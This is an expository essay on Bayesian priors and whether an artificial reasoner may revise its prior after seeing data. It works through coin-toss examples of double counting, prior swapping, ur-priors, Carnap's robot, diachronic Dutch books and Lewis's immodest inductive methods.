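# Can an artificial reasoner legitimately revise its own prior after learning from data?

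## Priors, updating and double counting

Bayesian reasoning is a method of learning from evidence. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and changes those probabilities by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. The arithmetic is the same for a person or a program. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on it appeared in 1763. It is now a standard tool in statistics, a theory of rational belief in philosophy, and one way of designing machines that learn.

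The rule only takes a reasoner from one set of probabilities to another, so the reasoner must already hold some probabilities, called its prior, before the evidence comes in. People choose priors by judgment, by convention and often for ease of computation, and they commonly wish for a different one after seeing the data. A machine able to edit its own code could replace its prior at that point. The worry is that it would then count the data twice, once in updating its beliefs by the rule and again in changing its prior. How serious this is depends on what the reasoner does when it "revises its prior", since the phrase covers several quite different acts.

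### One toss of a coin

Suppose a coin is one of two types that look alike. Type A lands heads with probability 0.75 and type B with probability 0.25. The reasoner has no reason to favour either type, so it gives each a prior probability of 0.5. Someone tosses the coin once, and it lands heads.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence that the reasoner observed, here 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence (the upright bar stands for "given"):

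P(A | heads) = P(A) × P(heads | A) / P(heads)

The denominator is the overall probability of heads across both types, 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. The posterior for A is therefore 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, and the posterior for B is 0.25. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors sum to one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In betting odds, the reasoner began at 1 to 1 and moved to 3 to 1 in favour of A, because heads is three times as likely under A as under B.

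This way of moving to the posterior is called conditioning. The tutorial in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains it in steps, without a formula. Before the toss there are four possibilities: A with heads (0.375), A with tails (0.125), B with heads (0.125) and B with tails (0.375). When the coin lands heads, both cases with tails are ruled out and their probability drops to zero. The reasoner then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor, here two, so that they sum to one. This preserves the ratio between them, which seems right because the evidence is true in both cases and so gives no reason to favour either.

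One long-standing argument for obeying the laws of probability uses bets. In an example from the same tutorial, an agent gives a proposition probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30, which sum to more than one. If the agent will pay for bets at its own probabilities, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Probabilities that obey the laws are called coherent, and no Dutch book of this simple kind exists against them.

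Coherent reasoners can make different predictions from the same data. After one head, the coin reasoner's probability that the next toss will land heads is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, up from 0.5, so it expects the future to resemble the past. Another reasoner might assign equal prior probability to every possible sequence of heads and tails. It would be just as coherent, but after a hundred heads in a row it would still give the next toss a 0.5 probability of landing heads. The prior determines whether and how a reasoner generalises, so revising it changes how the reasoner learns. A prior is one form of what machine learning calls inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning system favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well.

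### Counting one head twice

The reasoner has seen its head and stands at 0.75 for A. Suppose it now decides that 0.5 was evidently too low a place to start, resets its prior to 0.75 on the strength of that head, and then analyses its data, which consist of the same head. Bayes' rule gives

0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9

This is the right answer for a reasoner that began at 0.5 and saw two heads. There was only one.

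The general form follows in two lines. The reset prior is proportional to the original prior times the likelihood. Conditioning on the same data multiplies by the likelihood again, so the result is proportional to

prior × likelihood²

The reasoner could keep updating on the same toss. Each pass multiplies the odds on A by three, and after five passes they are 243 to 1, a probability above 0.99. Some work in machine learning deliberately raises the likelihood to a power above one, producing what researchers call cold posteriors. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) report in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the main criticism of this practice is that it overcounts the data.

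A reasoner can legitimately use its posterior as the prior for its next update, and Bayesians do this all the time. If someone tosses the coin again and gets a second head, the reasoner properly starts from 0.75 and arrives at 0.9. *Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine* (2012) gives the exact condition: the likelihood of the second datum has to be its probability given the hypothesis *and the first datum*. For a fresh toss, the first datum makes no difference, because each type of coin has the same chance of heads every time, so the likelihoods are still 0.75 and 0.25. But if the "second datum" is the first head again, its probability given that the reasoner has already seen it is 1 under both hypotheses. Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018), in *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data*, apply Bayes' formula and find that the second posterior equals the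 first. In the coin case, multiplying 0.75 and 0.25 each by 1 changes nothing. A reasoner that conditions correctly can therefore look at the same evidence as often as it likes without changing its posterior, whereas the double counter mistakenly treats a head it already knows about as a new toss.

A bookmaker can profit from this error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes David Lewis's general method for doing so against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditioning. In the coin example, before the toss, the reasoner sells for $75 a ticket that pays $100 if the coin is type A, with the sale cancelled and the money refunded if the toss lands tails. It also buys for $7.50 a ticket that pays $15 if the toss lands heads. Both prices are fair by its own probabilities, which put A at 0.75 given heads. If the toss lands tails, the sale is cancelled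 and the reasoner loses the $7.50. If it lands heads, the reasoner moves its probability for A to 0.9 and willingly pays $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin is type A. This ticket offsets the one it sold, leaving it down $15 on the pair. The heads ticket pays $15, which covers that loss, but the reasoner is still down the $7.50 it paid for the heads ticket.

However, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if the reasoner is committed in advance to moving to 0.9 on heads. If the reasoner had no such plan and changed its prior unexpectedly, the bookmaker would have no basis for setting up the first two bets. The argument therefore counts against a standing policy of double counting, but it does not by itself rule out every unplanned change of prior.

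In statistical practice, double counting usually produces overconfidence. If an estimate has a bell-shaped posterior that started from a nearly flat prior, using that posterior as the prior for the same data leaves the estimate unchanged but shrinks its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, by about 29 per cent, because the apparent amount of data has doubled. Zhang (2025), in *How to Politely Re-dip Your Chip!*, simulated this practice for a kind of model common in educational research, with 1,000 artificial samples in each of 72 conditions. Zhang first analysed each sample with a very vague prior, then built new priors from the results and analysed the same sample again. The tighter the recycled prior, the more the second analysis understated uncertainty. The best remedy was a weakly informative prior, followed by splitting the data at random, setting the prior with one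 half and conditioning on the other, which amounts to ordinary updating in two steps.

Statisticians use the phrase "using the data twice" loosely. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, call it a rather vague concept. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, had asked for a precise definition and remarked that some people apply the charge even to computing a posterior and then finding its peak, which seems harmless. Here, double counting has a narrower meaning: the same evidence affects a conclusion twice, as if it were two independent pieces of evidence. The test is whether the final probabilities differ from those obtained by conditioning once, correctly.

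### Exchanging one prior for another

A reasoner can change its prior after the data are in without committing this error. Suppose that after the toss it finds it had misread the supplier's label, which states that only one coin in four is type A. The prior should have been 0.25. The reasoner could go back and start again, but it can also correct the posterior it already has:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new prior / old prior)

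The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, the value for A is 0.75 × (0.25 / 0.5) = 0.375, and the value for B is 0.25 × (0.75 / 0.5) = 0.375. These are equal, so the new posterior for A is 0.5. Starting again from a prior of 0.25 for A gives the same posterior.

The formula works because the old posterior is proportional to the old prior times the likelihood. Dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one replaces the prior and still counts the likelihood exactly once. Neiswanger and Xing (2016), in *Post-Inference Prior Swapping*, use the formula to save computation: an analyst works out a posterior under a convenient prior that nobody believes, then exchanges that prior for a realistic one without going back to the data. The method of exchange can matter a lot. In one of their examples, the correct average under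 the new prior was 7.99. Reweighting a hundred million random draws from the old posterior gave 3.67, because hardly any of them fell where the new prior was concentrated. Ten thousand new draws from the swapped distribution gave 7.98. The exchange cannot bring in a hypothesis that the old prior excluded, because the formula would then require dividing by zero.

The arithmetic does not show where the new prior came from. If the reasoner chose a new prior of 0.75 for A because of the head, the products are 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 for A and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for B. The posterior for A is then 0.9, which again counts the head twice. Replacing the prior avoids double counting only if the reasoner chose the new one without using the head. A prior based on the supplier's label meets this condition, because the label would have read the same if the coin had landed tails.

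A reasoner can sometimes repair a contaminated prior. *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (Egidi, Pauli and Torelli, 2017) describes a correction, due to the statistician Darnieder, for priors that depend on a known summary of the data. The reasoner divides the prior by the likelihood of that summary, then conditions on all the data. In the coin case, the contaminated prior has odds of 3 to 1. Dividing out the head returns the odds to 1 to 1, and conditioning then gives a probability of 0.75. If the summary contains everything in the data that bears on the hypotheses, the contaminated prior was already the posterior, and there is nothing left to learn from those data.

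The repair requires an exact account of how the data shaped the prior, and a person who has glanced at the results and then settled on 0.6 for mixed reasons cannot give one. Holcblat and Grønneberg raise a similar problem for classical significance tests, using the example of an American econometrician who studies the American economy and has lived through much of the data. The textbook procedure avoids the problem by requiring the analyst to choose the prior without reference to the data, though Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, think that a robust analysis has to go beyond this procedure. A program that logs each of its own steps might be better able than a person to identify what its new prior depended on.

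### Three meanings of "prior"

So far "prior" has meant the probabilities held just before a given piece of evidence. Each piece of evidence therefore has its own prior, which was 0.5 before the first head and 0.75 before the second. Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, observes that it makes no sense to talk of changing a prior of this sort. The reasoner gave A a probability of 0.5 before the toss, and nothing it does later can change that.

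"Prior" can also mean the probabilities a reasoner started with before it had any evidence, which are likewise a fact about the past. *How to Use Experimental Data to Compute the Probability of Your Theory* (2011) says that physicists sometimes call this an "uberprior", and that updating it with all the observations at once gives the same result as updating it with one at a time. A person's starting point is hard to identify, because nobody remembers having beliefs but no evidence. For a program, it may be the state it was in when its designers first switched it on.

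Ye's own topic is different from these. It is a hypothetical set of probabilities that serves as the reasoner's standard for weighing evidence. At any time, the reasoner ought to believe what this standard yields when conditioned on its evidence. The coin reasoner's standard assigns A a probability of 0.5 on no evidence, 0.75 on one head and 0.9 on two. The standard need not match what the reasoner believed at any moment and, unlike a past belief, it can change. Suppose the reasoner has seen only one head, and that evidence led it to 0.75 yesterday but leads it to 0.5 today. The reasoner has changed how it weighs its evidence without learning anything about the coin.

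Philosophers call a function in this role an ur-prior, and many hold that a rational reasoner keeps a single one throughout. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes three uses of the term. Some philosophers take an ur-prior to be the reasoner's actual first beliefs, and others take it to be the reasoner's evidential standards. On a third view, it is any function that stands in the right relation to the reasoner's beliefs and evidence over time. The dispute about revising priors is over whether a reasoner may revise its evidential standards.

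### Four acts called revision

Conditioning is the least controversial of them. When the head takes A from 0.5 to 0.75, the prior for the next toss changes but the standard doesn't. Most Bayesians treat conditioning and coherence as the two core norms of rational belief. Meacham collects eight complaints against conditioning, one of which applies to the double counter. Suppose that reasoner is at 0.9 by mistake and now sees a real second head. Conditioning moves it to about 0.96, which keeps the error, since two heads support only 0.9. Recomputing from an ur-prior would correct the mistake. This would change the reasoner's current beliefs but not its standard, so it should not count against the view that standards ought to stay fixed.

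Learning about a hyperparameter, a quantity that fixes which prior in a family is in use, looks more like changing a prior, but it is also conditioning. Suppose the coin came from one of two equally likely boxes. In the first, nine coins in ten are type A; in the second, one in ten. The share of type A coins in the box is the hyperparameter, and averaging over the boxes gives the familiar prior of 0.5. A head has probability 0.7 if the coin came from the first box and 0.3 if it came from the second, so after one head the reasoner gives the first box a probability of 0.7. The probability that a *new* coin from the same box is type A is now 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The head has legitimately changed the prior for the next coin, while the posterior for the coin already tossed is still 0.75.

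A model of this kind, with probabilities over priors, is a hierarchical model. It follows the principle that Robert (2011) states for Bayesians generally in *Error and Inference*, which is to use the data once, to form the posterior on every unknown component, here including the box. Controversy begins when someone reuses the improved figure of 0.66 as the prior for the coin already tossed. Conditioning on that coin's head again gives about 0.85, but the correct answer is 0.75. Empirical Bayes estimates a prior from the data and then uses it to analyse the same data. Its users knowingly accept a similar risk, and many statisticians think it is worth taking.

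Conditioning cannot add hypotheses. Suppose the coin lands heads ten times running. The reasoner gives type A odds of 59,049 to 1, but a two-headed coin, which it never considered, would make those ten heads almost eighteen times as probable as type A does. Conditioning only rescales existing probabilities, so conditioning on more heads will never introduce the two-headed coin. Hardly anyone denies that a reasoner should be able to take up a hypothesis it had missed. The dispute is over how much probability the new hypothesis should get, where that probability should come from, and whether evidence that prompted the idea may also count in its favour. Even how to describe the change is disputed. Two of the options Meacham lists are that the reasoner had no earlier probability for the new theory and that learning of the theory changes the reasoner's ur-prior.

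Replacing the standard is the most contested of the four. Here the reasoner has the same hypotheses and the same single head, and has found no misread label, but it switches from a standard that gives A 0.5 on no evidence to one that gives it 0.25. Ye sets out several arguments against ever doing so. They are that conditioning changes no probabilities without new evidence, that one should not abandon beliefs without a specific reason to doubt them, that long-term plans need stable opinions, and that, on the usual measures of accuracy, any coherent reasoner expects its present standard to be more accurate than every alternative. Ye finds the accuracy argument the hardest to resist, but replies that a reasoner who also cares about its later accuracy may sometimes do better to switch, if switching leads it to evidence it would otherwise have missed. Working statisticians seldom discuss the matter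 in terms of standards, but they disagree about a more everyday case, whether to go back and rework the prior because the posterior looks absurd. Gelman and Yao (2020) recommend doing so in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*.

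## The view that one fixed prior lies behind all learning

Some philosophers hold that a rational reasoner keeps a single ur-prior throughout. On their view, whenever the reasoner seems to revise its prior, it is either learning in the ordinary way or making a mistake.

### The rule and what it leaves open

Meacham calls the rule behind this view ur-prior conditionalization. If a reasoner has the ur-prior *up* and its current evidence is E, its degree of belief in any hypothesis H should be

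cr(H) = up(H | E)

where cr stands for "credence", the philosophers' word for a degree of belief. The rule is silent where the right-hand side has no value, as when the ur-prior gives E probability zero. Ordinary conditioning starts from yesterday's beliefs and adds today's evidence, whereas a reasoner following this rule goes back to the ur-prior each time and conditions on all its evidence at once. The two routes lead to the same place unless the reasoner has made an error or lost some evidence.

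On all three of Meacham's readings, an ur-prior is what the reasoner ought to believe with no evidence at all, but the readings differ over whether it can change. It cannot change if it is the reasoner's actual first beliefs. It also cannot change if it is a function that only has to stand in the right relation to the reasoner's beliefs and evidence, because one function then has to fit the reasoner's whole life. It can change if it represents the reasoner's evidential standards, because these depend on the reasoner's present state of mind, which can itself change. The relevant state may be its dispositions to form beliefs, perhaps, or its opinions about what it ought to believe on various evidence.

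Meacham finds it most promising to read ur-priors as standards that are also subject to further norms of rationality, because this reading answers the widest range of complaints against ordinary conditioning. Meacham doesn't explain how standards ought to change, and allows that there may be no norms for changing them. So someone can accept the rule and still think that ur-priors are open to revision, and the claim that they are not needs a separate argument.

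### Carnap's robot

In "The Aim of Inductive Logic" (1962), Rudolf Carnap illustrates this view by imagining the design of a robot that takes in observations and acts on its beliefs. The designer must supply an initial probability function, and the robot's beliefs at any later moment are that function conditioned on all the observations it has stored.

Carnap used "credence" for the robot's beliefs at a given moment and "credibility function" for its lasting disposition to form beliefs from evidence. We judge people's morals more by their settled character than by a single act, and Carnap thought we should likewise judge a reasoner's rationality by its credibility function, since we can learn little from beliefs without knowing the evidence behind them.

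The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that different requirements apply to credibility and credence. Suppose the robot has found that objects *a* and *b* have some property and has observed nothing about *c* or *d*. Carnap required its credibility function to give *c* and *d* the same probability of having the property, because the evidence bears on both in the same way. He did not require credence to have this symmetry. A robot that has since learned something about *c* may rationally expect different things of *c* and *d*.

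Symmetry still leaves the designer a choice. Four tosses of a coin can come out in sixteen sequences, with anywhere from zero to four heads. A function that Carnap proposed in 1950 gives each of the five possible totals a probability of 1/5 and divides that equally among the sequences with that total. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, and the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is 1/5 + 1/10 + 1/30 = 1/3. After one head, the robot therefore gives a second head a probability of 2/3. A designer could instead give each of the sixteen sequences a probability of 1/16. That function is just as symmetrical, but a robot using it would always give heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2, whatever it had seen. No observation could move a robot from one of these functions to the other, because conditioning only calculates new probabilities from the function the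 robot already has.

Carnap thought that people, unlike the robot, could change their inductive methods. In 1952 he compared this to replacing "a saw or an automobile" that no longer satisfies its owner. He later preferred to choose a method on principle rather than by its record. *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* (French 2015) quotes a 1966 passage in which he still describes the rules as tentative and liable to replacement. The robot's designer can replace its function, which the robot cannot do by conditioning.

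### Redescribing revision, and losing evidence

The reasoner that misread the supplier's label seemed to revise its prior that the coin was type A from 0.5 to 0.25. A defender of the fixed ur-prior would say that the reasoner corrected its evidence and kept the same ur-prior, which assigned type A a probability of 0.5 given a label of one half and 0.25 given a label of one quarter. The reasoner first conditioned on the wrong label and one head, which gave 0.75, and later on the right label and the same head, which gave 0.5. Much of what scientists call revising a prior fits this pattern. For example, a researcher who has watched many promising results fail to replicate, and now starts each analysis from a more sceptical prior, has conditioned on those failures.

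The rule also gives sensible results when a reasoner loses evidence. In Meacham's example, someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets. Ordinary conditioning can never lower a probability of 1, so this person would have to stay certain of heads without remembering why. Under the ur-prior rule, the probability returns to 0.5 because the person conditions only on the evidence they still have. Likewise, if someone erased the coin reasoner's record of its one head, the reasoner's probability for type A would return from 0.75 to 0.5.

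A robot that leaves the factory with a fact already in its memory is a harder case for this view. If the ur-prior is the robot's initial beliefs, the robot must remain certain of the fact even after someone deletes it. Reading the ur-prior as a set of standards avoids this, because the standards can give the fact a middling probability even though the robot never did.

Some philosophers see no need for a rule for forgetful reasoners. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, compares Bayesian norms to a description of perfect tournament chess, which sets an ideal and isn't meant to guide players with limited abilities.

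### Conservatism, planning and uniqueness

Some changes of mind are hard to redescribe as conditioning a fixed prior on new evidence. Suppose two theories fit all the evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other ties more phenomena together. A scientist who has favoured the simpler theory comes to care less about simplicity and more about unification, and now favours the other theory, though she has no new evidence. A defender of the fixed ur-prior has to say that she has gone wrong. Several arguments support that verdict. One appeals to expected accuracy and needs separate treatment; the others concern stability, rational agreement and money.

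Conservatism is the principle that a reasoner should keep its opinions unless it has a particular reason to doubt them. It has to apply to standards rather than beliefs, or it would imply that the double counter should stay at 0.9. It also supports only a presumption. The scientist may well think she has a reason for doubt, and conservatism does not establish that only new evidence could provide such a reason.

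The philosopher Michael Titelbaum objects to shifting standards because they damage reasoning that takes time. Plans suffer in a similar way. Suppose that on Wednesday the coin reasoner must bet $100 at even odds on the type of the coin. On Monday it gives each type 0.5, so without more evidence it expects to break even. One toss would leave it 75 per cent sure of one type or the other, with an expected profit of $50, so it pays $20 for a toss to be made on Wednesday morning. On Tuesday it learns nothing, but switches to a standard that gives type A 0.9. Its probability for A will now be 0.96 after heads and 0.75 after tails, so it will bet on A either way and has wasted the $20.

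A reasoner that changed its standard every week could never finish anything. However, the harm comes from changing at the wrong moment or too often, and it must be weighed against the harm of keeping a bad standard permanently. New evidence on Tuesday could have made the toss just as worthless, and nobody would treat that as a reason to ignore the evidence.

Brian Hedden's view would settle the question more firmly, because he accepts uniqueness, the thesis that any body of evidence fixes one rational state of belief. If uniqueness is true, there is only one rational ur-prior. A reasoner that has it could only change for the worse, but a reasoner that started with a different one ought to abandon it at once. Hedden also doesn't object to change as such. He rejects every rule that ties a person's beliefs today to their beliefs yesterday, because he doubts that anyone can explain what makes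 a later thinker the same thinker as an earlier one.

The practical difficulty with uniqueness is that nobody has written down the correct function. Meacham points out that saying a best function exists does not tell us what it is. Carnap's search is not encouraging, since he began with the single function described above and later accepted larger and larger families of functions.

### The Dutch book over time

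The bookmaker who profited from the double counter can profit from any planned departure from conditioning. *Against Conditionalization* (Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, 1988) sets out the philosopher Paul Teller's version of the method bet by bet, in order to attack it. Teller's version uses only ordinary tickets, with no cancelled sale. With a stake of 1, the coin reasoner that plans to move to 0.9 after heads makes the following trades, each at a price it considers fair.

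| Trade | Result if tails | Result if heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sells for 0.375 a ticket paying 1 if the coin is type A and the toss lands heads | +0.375 | +0.375, and owes 1 if type A |
| Sells for 0.375 a ticket paying 0.75 if the toss lands tails | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| Buys for 0.075 a ticket paying 0.15 if the toss lands heads | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| After heads, buys for 0.90 a ticket paying 1 if the coin is type A | no trade | −0.90, and the 1 it may owe is covered |
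| Total | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The first two tickets together have the same effect as the earlier sale of the bet at 0.75, and the last trade buys that bet back at 0.90. In general, the loss is the gap between the planned and the conditional probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Here the loss is 0.15 × 0.5. A plan to move to 0.6 after heads would lose the same amount, with every trade reversed except the purchase of the ticket that pays 0.15 on heads.

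Bacchus and colleagues deny that this tells us anything about belief. A reasoner competent in logic can see that the package must lose and can decline it, whatever its degrees of belief. The bookmaker needs a customer who has to accept every bet at prices the customer considers fair and who has no better use for the money in the meantime. Even for reasoners who expose themselves in this way, the risk may be worth taking if they meet such a bookmaker only one time in ten. A defender of the argument can answer that the bets only express in money a conflict that exists whether or not anyone places them. Before the toss, the reasoner holds that 0.75 is the fair price for the bet on A if heads comes up, yet it intends to pay 0.90 for that bet then.

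Their more interesting objection is that the reasoner can remove the conflict by changing its present bets instead of its plan. If it knows that it will be at 0.9 after heads, it can now value the ticket on "type A and heads" at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.375. Then the bookmaker has nothing to exploit, and the reasoner goes to 0.9 as planned. This is correct, but type A lands heads three times as often as type B, so conditioning on one head leads to 0.9 only from a prior of 0.75. To keep both its plan and its view of the two types of coin, the reasoner would have to adopt *now* the prior it meant to adopt later. The argument therefore leaves very little room for revisions planned in advance.

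Unplanned revisions are different because, as Bas van Fraassen observed, the bookmaker needs the reasoner to be committed in advance. Van Fraassen also extended the argument to people who merely think they may change their minds. In his example, as Bacchus and colleagues report it, someone gives a probability of 0.4 to accepting Darwin's theory a year from now, and 0.2 to accepting it although it is false. A bookmaker can sell this person three tickets, each at a fair price, for 0.7 in total, and be sure of paying back only a little over 0.5. To avoid a sure loss, the person must obey what van Fraassen called the reflection principle, which requires that their present probability for a claim, conditional on their giving it probability *r* in the future, be *r*.

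Bacchus and colleagues reply with a case from William Talbott. A man on his way to a party knows that drinking will make him feel certain, by the end of the evening, that he is fit to drive. He should not treat that future certainty as evidence that he will be. A bookmaker could make money from the difference between his present and later opinions, but the later opinion is the faulty one, and deferring to it now would be a worse mistake than losing the bets. A reasoner that foresees a possible change in its own standards therefore has to judge whether the change would be more like learning or more like the effect of alcohol.

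If the reasoner does not foresee the change at all, no one can set up the bets, and the question is whether the change was reasonable in itself. Bacchus and colleagues think it can be. Their example is a race between two equally good runners. The reasoner is almost sure of a tie and gives each runner a probability of 0.0017 of winning. It knows that the second runner badly needs to win, to save a dying daughter, but it has always thought such motives a poor guide to results. Then it learns only that one of the two has won. Conditioning keeps the two probabilities in the same ratio, so each runner should now have 0.5. The reasoner instead concludes that it must have underrated motives, since it had expected a tie and was wrong. Without having planned to, it gives more weight to what it already knew about the second runner's motive and comes to favour that runner.

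A Bayesian could say that the reasoner learned something about motives, but Bacchus and colleagues answer that this confuses evidence with the means of assessing it. A better reply for the Bayesian is that the original probabilities may never have been equal. Had the reasoner given the second runner 0.0034 and the first 0.0017, conditioning would have raised the second runner's probability to two thirds, and nobody can tell two such small numbers apart by introspection. This reply preserves the fixed ur-prior, but only by letting its defender choose the earlier probabilities after seeing the later ones.

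### Levi's revisable standards

Isaac Levi distinguished two relations that are both called "conditioning". The first connects what a reasoner would believe, at a single time, on different evidence. The second connects its earlier beliefs to its later ones. The second follows from the first only if the reasoner keeps the same standard for what to believe on given evidence. Levi called this standard a confirmational commitment, and saw no reason to make it immune to revision.

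Most Bayesians let a reasoner choose among many standards. Levi found it arbitrary to allow a free choice at the start and forbid changing it later, though keeping one standard for life would make sense if only one were rational. He still required a reasoner to have grounds for a change. A reasoner undecided between two standards can suspend judgment and work with both while it inquires further. In the coin case, a reasoner undecided between priors of 0.25 and 0.5 for type A would hold, after one head, only that the probability of type A lies from 0.5 to 0.75.

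Refusing to revise looks plainly wrong when a reasoner's starting probabilities break the laws of probability. Bacchus and colleagues argue that no amount of conditioning will fix such probabilities, and conclude that the only rational course is to "convert". Many defenders of a fixed ur-prior would accept this as correcting an error. The scientist who reconsidered the value of simplicity is a better case for Levi, because her old and new standards are both coherent.

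Levi's position needs an account of which reasons justify revising a standard. If a reasoner may adopt a new standard because of its data, then the double counter could cite its one head as grounds for its new prior. The reason for revising a standard must be separate from the evidence the reasoner will then weigh by that standard, or the reasoner must allow for the overlap.

### Can a fixed prior be found behind any change of mind?

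Defenders of the fixed ur-prior can also appeal to a theorem that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell published in 1982, and which Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends. Take a reasoner's probabilities before and after some shift, with no assumption about what caused it. Now enlarge the set of possibilities by adding propositions that the reasoner may have no words for. Can we do this so that the old probabilities stay as they were and the new ones result from conditioning on one of the additions? We can exactly when some fixed number B exists such that, for every possibility ω,

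new probability of ω ≤ B × old probability of ω

The condition is necessary because conditioning on a proposition of probability *q* can multiply another probability by at most 1/*q*. More surprisingly, the condition is also sufficient. If there are finitely many possibilities, it excludes only shifts that raise a probability from zero.

The double counter's move from 0.75 to 0.9 passes easily. The probability of type A grows by a factor of 1.2 and that of type B shrinks. To represent the move as conditioning, we add a signal that is certain to appear if the coin is type A and has a one in three chance of appearing if it is type B. The signal favours A by 3 to 1, as a head does, so adding it has the same effect as a second toss that landed heads, although no second toss took place.

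With infinitely many possibilities, some shifts in probability could not have come from any evidence of positive probability. Suppose a reasoner gives an endless list of hypotheses probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then changes them to 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, where the *n*th is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). The twentieth hypothesis becomes almost 2,500 times more probable, and this factor grows without limit further down the list, so no such evidence could have produced the change.

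Huttegger's extension is stricter because it considers every posterior the reasoner might reach. A shift to one of several possible posteriors counts as conditioning on an exhaustive set of alternatives only if the prior is a weighted average of those posteriors. A reasoner that starts at 0.5 and must move to either 0.6 or 0.9 fails this test. Whether the double counter fails depends on which of its beliefs we record. If we record only its probability for type A, it passes, because that probability moves to 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, which average to 0.5. If we also record its probabilities for the toss, it fails. Its probability for "type B with heads" starts at 0.125, then falls to 0.1 after heads or 0 after tails, and no weighted average of 0.1 and 0 is as high as 0.125.

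A single ur-prior is often too easy to find. Huttegger considers a model, due to Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, in which a person's beliefs at each time come from one underlying prior conditioned on that time's evidence. If we look only at the beliefs the person actually had, such a prior can lie behind certainty that something is true one day and certainty that it is false the next. Considering all the beliefs the person might have had at each time adds the mild restriction that no bet can look good on every possible opinion at the earlier time and bad on every possible opinion at the later one. Huttegger treats these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. The added propositions may be mathematical artefacts, and the theorem still applies to a reasoner with two possible future states of mind who, in either one, would be 90 per cent sure that it was in the other.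 Radical probabilists, who think that a reasoner can learn without conditioning on any proposition, can accept all this mathematics.

The same looseness makes it hard to detect departures from Bayes' rule. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines an analyst who knows exactly what a large group of people believed before and after each received a private signal, but not how they interpret signals. Their beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if the average posterior is nowhere more than some fixed multiple of the prior. Any posterior beliefs meet this condition if there are finitely many possibilities and the prior gave each of them some probability.

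In Molavi's example, everyone starts out giving probability 0.5 to the state of the world being "high". Afterwards a quarter of them give it 0.8 and the rest are certain of it. They could all be perfect Bayesians, even though everyone moving the same way looks like bias. This would be possible if they had expected, with probability 0.4375, another signal that would have proved the state "low" but never came. An analyst can rule this out only by assuming more about the group. If its members knew the true frequencies of the signals, their average posterior would have to equal the prior of 0.5, but it is 0.95. Even if they knew only which signals were possible, the prior would have to lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, but it is below both.

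The analyst cannot see the group's expectations about signals. Bacchus and colleagues remark in a footnote that a rational robot could carry a meter showing its degree of belief in any proposition. An engineer with such a meter could record the robot's conditional probabilities before a toss and compare them with its beliefs afterwards. If the meter showed 0.75 for type A given heads before the toss, and 0.9 for type A after a single head, the engineer could tell that the robot had not updated by conditioning. The engineer could not tell this from the robot's beliefs about the coin's type alone.

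## Whether a prior can recommend its own replacement

A reasoner deciding whether to keep its prior can estimate how accurate the prior and its alternatives are, but it must make those estimates using probabilities from that same prior, because it has no others. David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compared this to choosing among consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines, where a buyer has to trust one magazine's rankings before using them to decide which magazine to trust.

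Lewis used "inductive method" for any systematic way of using evidence to set degrees of belief. He called a method immodest if someone using it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as every rival. An immodest method is not necessarily a good one. Lewis illustrated this with a borrowed example, in which a fortune-teller checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes".

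Lack of immodesty is still a serious fault in a method. If a reasoner trusts a method and uses it to estimate that a rival would be more accurate, it should switch to the rival. If it then uses the rival to estimate that a third method would be more accurate, it should switch again, and it can stop only at an immodest method. Lewis concluded that stable trust requires immodesty, and that a choice among immodest methods must rest on other grounds. A reasoner whose prior failed this test would have a reason to revise it without appealing to an outside standard. Whether any coherent prior fails depends on how the reasoner measures accuracy.

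### Carnap's imaginary observations

Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that Carnap had described in 1952. To predict what kind of thing comes next, the reasoner takes the share of each kind in its sample, after adding λ (lambda) imaginary observations spread evenly over the *k* possible kinds. If *s* things have turned up and *s*ᵢ of them were of kind *i*, the probability that the next is of kind *i* is

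(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

A larger λ makes the reasoner learn more cautiously. For a coin, where *k* is 2, λ = 2 gives heads a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 after one head, as Carnap's 1950 function does. With λ = 0, which philosophers call the straight rule, the reasoner adopts the observed frequency, so one head makes it certain of another. With an infinite λ, it stays at 1/2 forever, like the robot that could not learn.

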